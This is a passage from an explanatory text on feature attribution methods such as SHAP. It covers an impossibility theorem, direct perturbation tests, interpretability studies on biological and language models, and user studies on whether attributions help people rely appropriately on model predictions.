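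A clear pattern in attribution scores does not always prove that a model uses a shortcut. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) examined models that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. Some of these models read the genes as a list, with the most active first, and the attributions were concentrated at the top. The models may have relied on those genes because they were informative or merely because they came early, and the scores fit both explanations.

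### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee better answers than guessing to some simple questions about a model. Examples are whether it responds to a watermark and whether a slightly higher income would lower an applicant's risk. The theorem has five conditions:

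- The method is complete, which is another name for satisfying the efficiency axiom.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The question is about what the model does as one feature moves within a certain range around the case, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
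- The analyst uses only the scores for that one case.

Under these conditions, any rule for answering the question from the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In a test of whether the model responds to a feature, sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of finding none when there is none. Each is the lowest value across the models in the class. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

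Suppose, for example, that two models predict default risk from income alone. Both predict a risk of 0.4 for an applicant who earns $30,000 and 0.2 at the baseline income of $50,000, so income has a SHAP value of +0.2 in both. In the first model, risk falls steadily as income rises. In the second, it rises until $32,000 and then falls. Earning $1,000 more would lower the applicant's predicted risk under the first model and increase it under the second, but she can't tell from the score which model she faces. Completeness makes the score equal the difference between the predictions at her income and at the baseline, which doesn't show how risk changes near her income.

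The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class. It doesn't show that SHAP is usually wrong, and it doesn't apply when the analyst knows the model is linear. It also doesn't cover scores for many cases plotted together, or measures such as PFI and LOCO, which are used to answer different questions.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range to see how often the problem arises in practice. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

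Part of the failure may come from the rule used to read the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues judged whether the output rises with a feature by checking whether the feature's score exceeded a threshold. That rule would do badly even for a linear model, where a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative SHAP value in every case where its value is below average. Integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average, which fits this explanation because no value is then below the baseline. Still, the researchers chose their rule to match published uses of the scores, so the results are a fair warning about common practice.

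### Testing the model directly

The way around the theorem is to change the feature and run the model again. The analyst's question is about the model's output near the case, and these runs measure exactly that, with no baseline involved. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how many runs are enough, provided that the prediction can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. If the analyst tries n random values within a distance δ of the original, the chance of detecting a response of size ε is at least

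1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and a feature with no effect never triggers a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when features have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers calculate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

Adebayo and colleagues used a direct test of this kind to confirm that they had planted the faults successfully. They added the tag to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the tagged class. It switched more than 85% of the time for models they classed as faulty and less than 10% of the time for those they classed as sound. No attribution method separated the two groups nearly as clearly. But the test requires someone to think of the tag, so attributions can still help by suggesting what to test, especially when a model has thousands of features.

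### Attribution in larger networks

In some settings, attributions can indicate which predictions to doubt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also studied a model that predicts how a cell responds when scientists alter one of its genes. They used simulated cells with 128 genes, so they knew which genes regulated which. For each alteration, they computed the share of the attribution that went to the input describing the alteration. Predictions tended to be worse when this share was low, and the rank correlation between the share and prediction quality was 0.897. The correlation was still 0.666 after they adjusted for the size and spread of the predicted changes.

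A biologist could compute this share before running the experiment, so it would be a useful warning sign. So far the evidence comes from one model and simulated cells. Across all genes, the model's error (0.855) was also larger than the error from predicting the average response (0.606). When the researchers treated only a few of the true connections as known, the attributions were a poor guide to the biology. The scores matched these connections better than they matched random targets, but no better than they matched randomly rewired networks in which each gene kept its number of connections.

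In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to separate this activity into thousands of distinct patterns, and trained a small classifier to tell from these patterns whether a film review was positive. They then compared each pattern's SHAP value with the effect of strengthening that pattern in the language model, measured by the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

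For 116 patterns and a neural-network classifier, the size of the SHAP values correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the interventions' effects, and the signs were not reliably related. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. But the SHAP values explained the added classifier, whereas the interventions changed the language model, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two models rather than from SHAP.

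Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to see whether SHAP could identify the patterns that an edit had changed. It did this fairly well when they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence (AUC 0.79), but hardly better than chance when they deleted the one emotional word (AUC 0.52). They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many patterns. Another, simpler reason may be that most patterns are inactive most of the time, so a pattern that the deletion turns off returns to roughly its baseline value, where its SHAP value is close to zero.

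## Do attributions help people trust the right models?

A correct attribution can still lead someone to a bad decision. A loan officer who sees that a model relied mainly on income and debt may accept a prediction she would otherwise have questioned, which helps only if the prediction was right.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Trustworthiness always concerns something specific, such as predicting defaults accurately or treating men and women alike. If a loan officer trusts a model because its software looks professional, her trust is unwarranted even if the model is good, because she would trust a bad model with the same software just as much.

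The definition leads to a test in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Attributions would do well on this test if they made people quicker to lose trust in a model that had become worse. Jacovi and colleagues add that people must have something to lose, so asking whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures very little.

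### Following and overriding advice

Most experiments look at single decisions instead, since even a good model is sometimes wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars, distinguishes four outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) |
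| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

The accuracy of the final decisions doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a loan officer is right in 70 of 100 cases on her own and the model is right in 80. If she copies the model every time, her accuracy rises to 80% even though she hasn't judged any of its advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the model's advice, and then decided again. This design allows two measures that are more informative. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when they were wrong at first and the model is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the model is wrong. The loan officer who always copies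 the model scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Second opinions helped, as did "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they accept the AI's advice. But 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system, so the results may not apply to a trained loan officer using a real model.

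### Visible coefficients and an odd apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions nearly always predicted the same price for a given apartment.

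People shown the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown the eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed their model's predictions.

The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. The apartment had no true sale price to compare with, but people without any model gave lower estimates. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected its prediction less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

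This was probably because the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note saying that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference between the groups. A loan officer might likewise do better if she studied the application before looking at any explanation.

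Coefficients are closely related to attributions in a linear model, but they aren't the same thing. A SHAP chart would have shown a large positive bar for bathrooms, but we can't tell from the experiments whether that would have alerted people to the problem or made the high price seem justified.

### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. Five used SHAP plots, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be plotted directly.

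The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The model's predictions therefore jumped at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious there, and only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One ran a separate test on age and said, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!", although both results reflected the same corrupted column.

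Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real plots, and the rest saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearranged plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they did look at the content. But the rearrangement did not significantly affect how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or how many voiced suspicions. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready.

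These ratings don't directly measure warranted trust, because the researchers changed the plots but not the model. Someone who ignored a scrambled plot and relied on the model's accuracy would have had a good reason to recommend the model. The written answers are more worrying, because some people who saw scrambled plots made up stories to explain them, and one concluded that the supposed top features made "actual sense".

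People who used SHAP also read their plots less accurately than people who used the GAM, and found the task more demanding. With scrambled plots, they were less sceptical of the model. Some of the trouble may therefore come from how SHAP plots present the scores.

### More confidence, but no more accuracy

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they remove features. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw either no explanation or a chart of the four features with the largest scores and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence.

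None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence. Compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional draws, 1.55 times as high with a version that compares the case with similar cases that get a different prediction, and 1.49 times as high with a baseline set at the average.

The accuracy result is compatible with moderate effects in either direction. For the version with a baseline of zero, the odds ratio for a correct decision was 1.04, and its standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. For someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to an accuracy between 74% and 86% with one.

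Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Higher confidence alone doesn't prove automation bias, since people could have made the same decisions and felt surer of them. But if analysts ask a colleague to review only the cases they're unsure about, extra confidence means the colleague will see fewer of their mistakes.

Technical benchmarks poorly predicted which explanations people would find clear. The baseline of zero did best on a common test of faithfulness, which removes the top-ranked features and checks how quickly the model becomes uncertain, but participants were least likely to call its explanations clear. They found explanations clearest when the method drew a value for each missing feature independently, even though this creates more unrealistic cases than drawing them together.

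Explanations in words can also increase reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which recorded 6,400 decisions, people followed an AI system's predictions more often when a language model added a neutral explanation. That is an improvement only if they followed more correct predictions and no more wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) examined cases where the AI was wrong in a task about tutoring. Written reasoning made people more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, while highlighting parts of the text, which is closer to feature attribution, had no notable effect. Tutors repeated fewer mistakes overall than people recruited online, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they saw only the written reasoning.

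### Scoring sleep recordings

The most favourable of these results comes from professionals doing their usual work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) asked eight sleep scorers to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain activity. An AI system suggested where arousals began, either from the start of scoring or after the scorers had done a first pass on their own. In the transparent condition, scorers also saw the system's confidence, its decision threshold, and attributions for the different signals in the recording.

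The study measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked events that are real with the share of real events that scorers marked. The table shows F1 scores for the recordings that scorers first marked unaided, under two standards for which events count as real.

| Standard | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations from the clinic whose records trained the AI | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
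| Consensus of the scorers and the clinic | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The AI system brought the scorers closer to the clinic's way of marking arousals but not to the consensus, because they found more of the consensus events but also marked more false ones. One scorer accepted so many suggestions that they found 75 of the 76 consensus events, but their false alarms rose from 156 to 236. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, the scorers generally couldn't tell the system's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. However, the consensus somewhat favours unaided work, because it includes the scorers' own unaided marks.

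The paper's main result is that transparent assistance during the second pass improved performance by about 30% over black-box assistance. Performance here means the scorers' F1 divided by the AI system's F1 on the same recording. With transparent assistance, the scorers reached 0.59 on a recording where the system alone scored 0.66, a ratio of 0.90. With black-box assistance, they reached 0.52 on a different recording where the system scored 0.75, a ratio of 0.69. The scorers' own F1 was only 13% higher with transparent assistance, and some of that gain could reflect the difference between the recordings. The attributions might not have caused the rest, since the transparent condition also showed confidence scores.

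Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. They may have good reasons, such as wanting to match a clinic's standard, but their approval isn't evidence that the explanations helped them catch errors.

Kraft and colleagues also describe more encouraging results. Prinster and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists were more accurate with local explanations based on features than with explanations based on typical examples. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians but did not significantly help experts.

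### When the top features look sensible

People often judge a model by whether its most important features make sense. One participant in the survey by Kaur and colleagues approved the income model partly because "the top features are reasonable". Another doubted it because marital status ranked first.

A sensible ranking can hide a serious fault. Suppose the amount a lender recovers from a defaulted loan, in thousands of dollars above or below the average, is

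2 × income − debt + noise

Income and debt are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 4. Because of a scaling error, the lender's model predicts 4 × income − 2 × debt. Income has two thirds of the total mean absolute SHAP value and debt has one third, as in the correct model, and both features push the predictions in the right direction. But the model's squared error is 9, the same as if it predicted the average for everyone. It still ranks borrowers correctly, but it's useless for deciding how much money to set aside for losses. Permutation importance would not reveal the problem either, with scores of 16 for income and 4 for debt, but the SAGE scores would, because both are zero.

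A good model can also produce an odd feature ranking. Suppose borrowers' reported incomes include seasonal overtime, which is unrelated to how much they repay. An accurate model subtracts the usual overtime for the month of the application, so the month ranks near the top. A reviewer might reject the model for relying on the month, even though the month corrects the income figure, much as age does its correcting in the blood-pressure example.

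In the sleep study, abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing ranked as the most important signals, although clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain-wave signal. The model may have learned that disturbed breathing often causes arousals. The ranking may also be partly an artefact of the attribution method, which used random noise as its baseline. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort the scores of some signals. By the consensus standard, the model's F1 did not differ significantly from the average scorer's.

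A sensible ranking should reassure a reviewer less if faulty models often produce one too. Suppose 80% of the models that reach a reviewer are sound, and that 90% of sound models and 70% of faulty ones have sensible rankings. A sensible ranking then raises the chance that a model is sound from 80% to only 84%. An odd ranking lowers it to 57%, which is a reason to investigate the model but not to reject it. The check is more useful for faults that nearly always produce an odd ranking, such as a file number among the inputs.

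According to Jacovi and colleagues, users can trust a model because of its reasoning only if they understand how it really reaches its decisions and this matches what they already consider good reasoning. A list of top features doesn't meet the first condition, because it leaves out how the model uses them. Users who don't know what good reasoning looks like for the task can't meet the second. A model's owner can also make its attributions look harmless, so an outside auditor has even less reason to accept a sensible ranking as proof that the model is trustworthy.

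### Should attribution have a smaller role?

Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank of England's model review division, argued on the staff blog in June 2026 that attribution shouldn't be the main way of understanding a model. The post gives their own views, not the Bank's policy. They base their argument partly on their experiment with correlated features. They also worry that rankings encourage people to build stories around features that played no real part, and so create unwarranted confidence. They consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too demanding and fragile for routine use.

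The Apple Card is an example of what attribution can miss. In 2019, women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender wasn't an input to the model. An attribution chart of the model's inputs would therefore have no bar for gender. Comparing the limits of similar men and women directly addresses whether women receive lower ones.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest "what if" tests, which change the inputs in a planned way, much like the direct tests of Bilodeau and colleagues. Their post doesn't develop the idea. Such tests can also create impossible records, for instance if the reviewer changes the loan amount but not the monthly repayment. But the reviewer chooses the change and can see that it's unrealistic, whereas a SHAP value may average over thousands of such cases without the reviewer seeing them.

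Christoph Molnar, the first author of *General Pitfalls*, defends using imperfect methods in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He argues that examples of misleading explanations don't show that a method does more harm than good overall, just as an electric shock from a toaster doesn't show that nobody should own one. In his experience, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and SHAP usually give a coherent picture of a model. He accepts that people should stop using a method that does more harm than good, but thinks it is infeasible to measure this across all applications, because that would require a representative sample of applications and a way to measure success.

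However, researchers can measure it for one application at a time, as the user studies do. These studies give little support to the claim that attributions have a net benefit when someone is deciding whether to accept a particular prediction. Charts of Shapley values didn't make the fraud reviewers measurably more accurate, and some of the charts made them more confident. A lender that wants to show such charts to its loan officers should therefore test the charts first, using cases where the model is wrong.

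Molnar's argument is stronger for developers who use attributions to decide what to investigate next, as when attributions led Lundberg and colleagues to the broken link in the hospital's records. The observations by Kaur and colleagues come closest to testing this use. Four of the 11 participants noticed the jump at age 38, but all 11 had one of the two tools, so we can't know how many would have found it by plotting the data.
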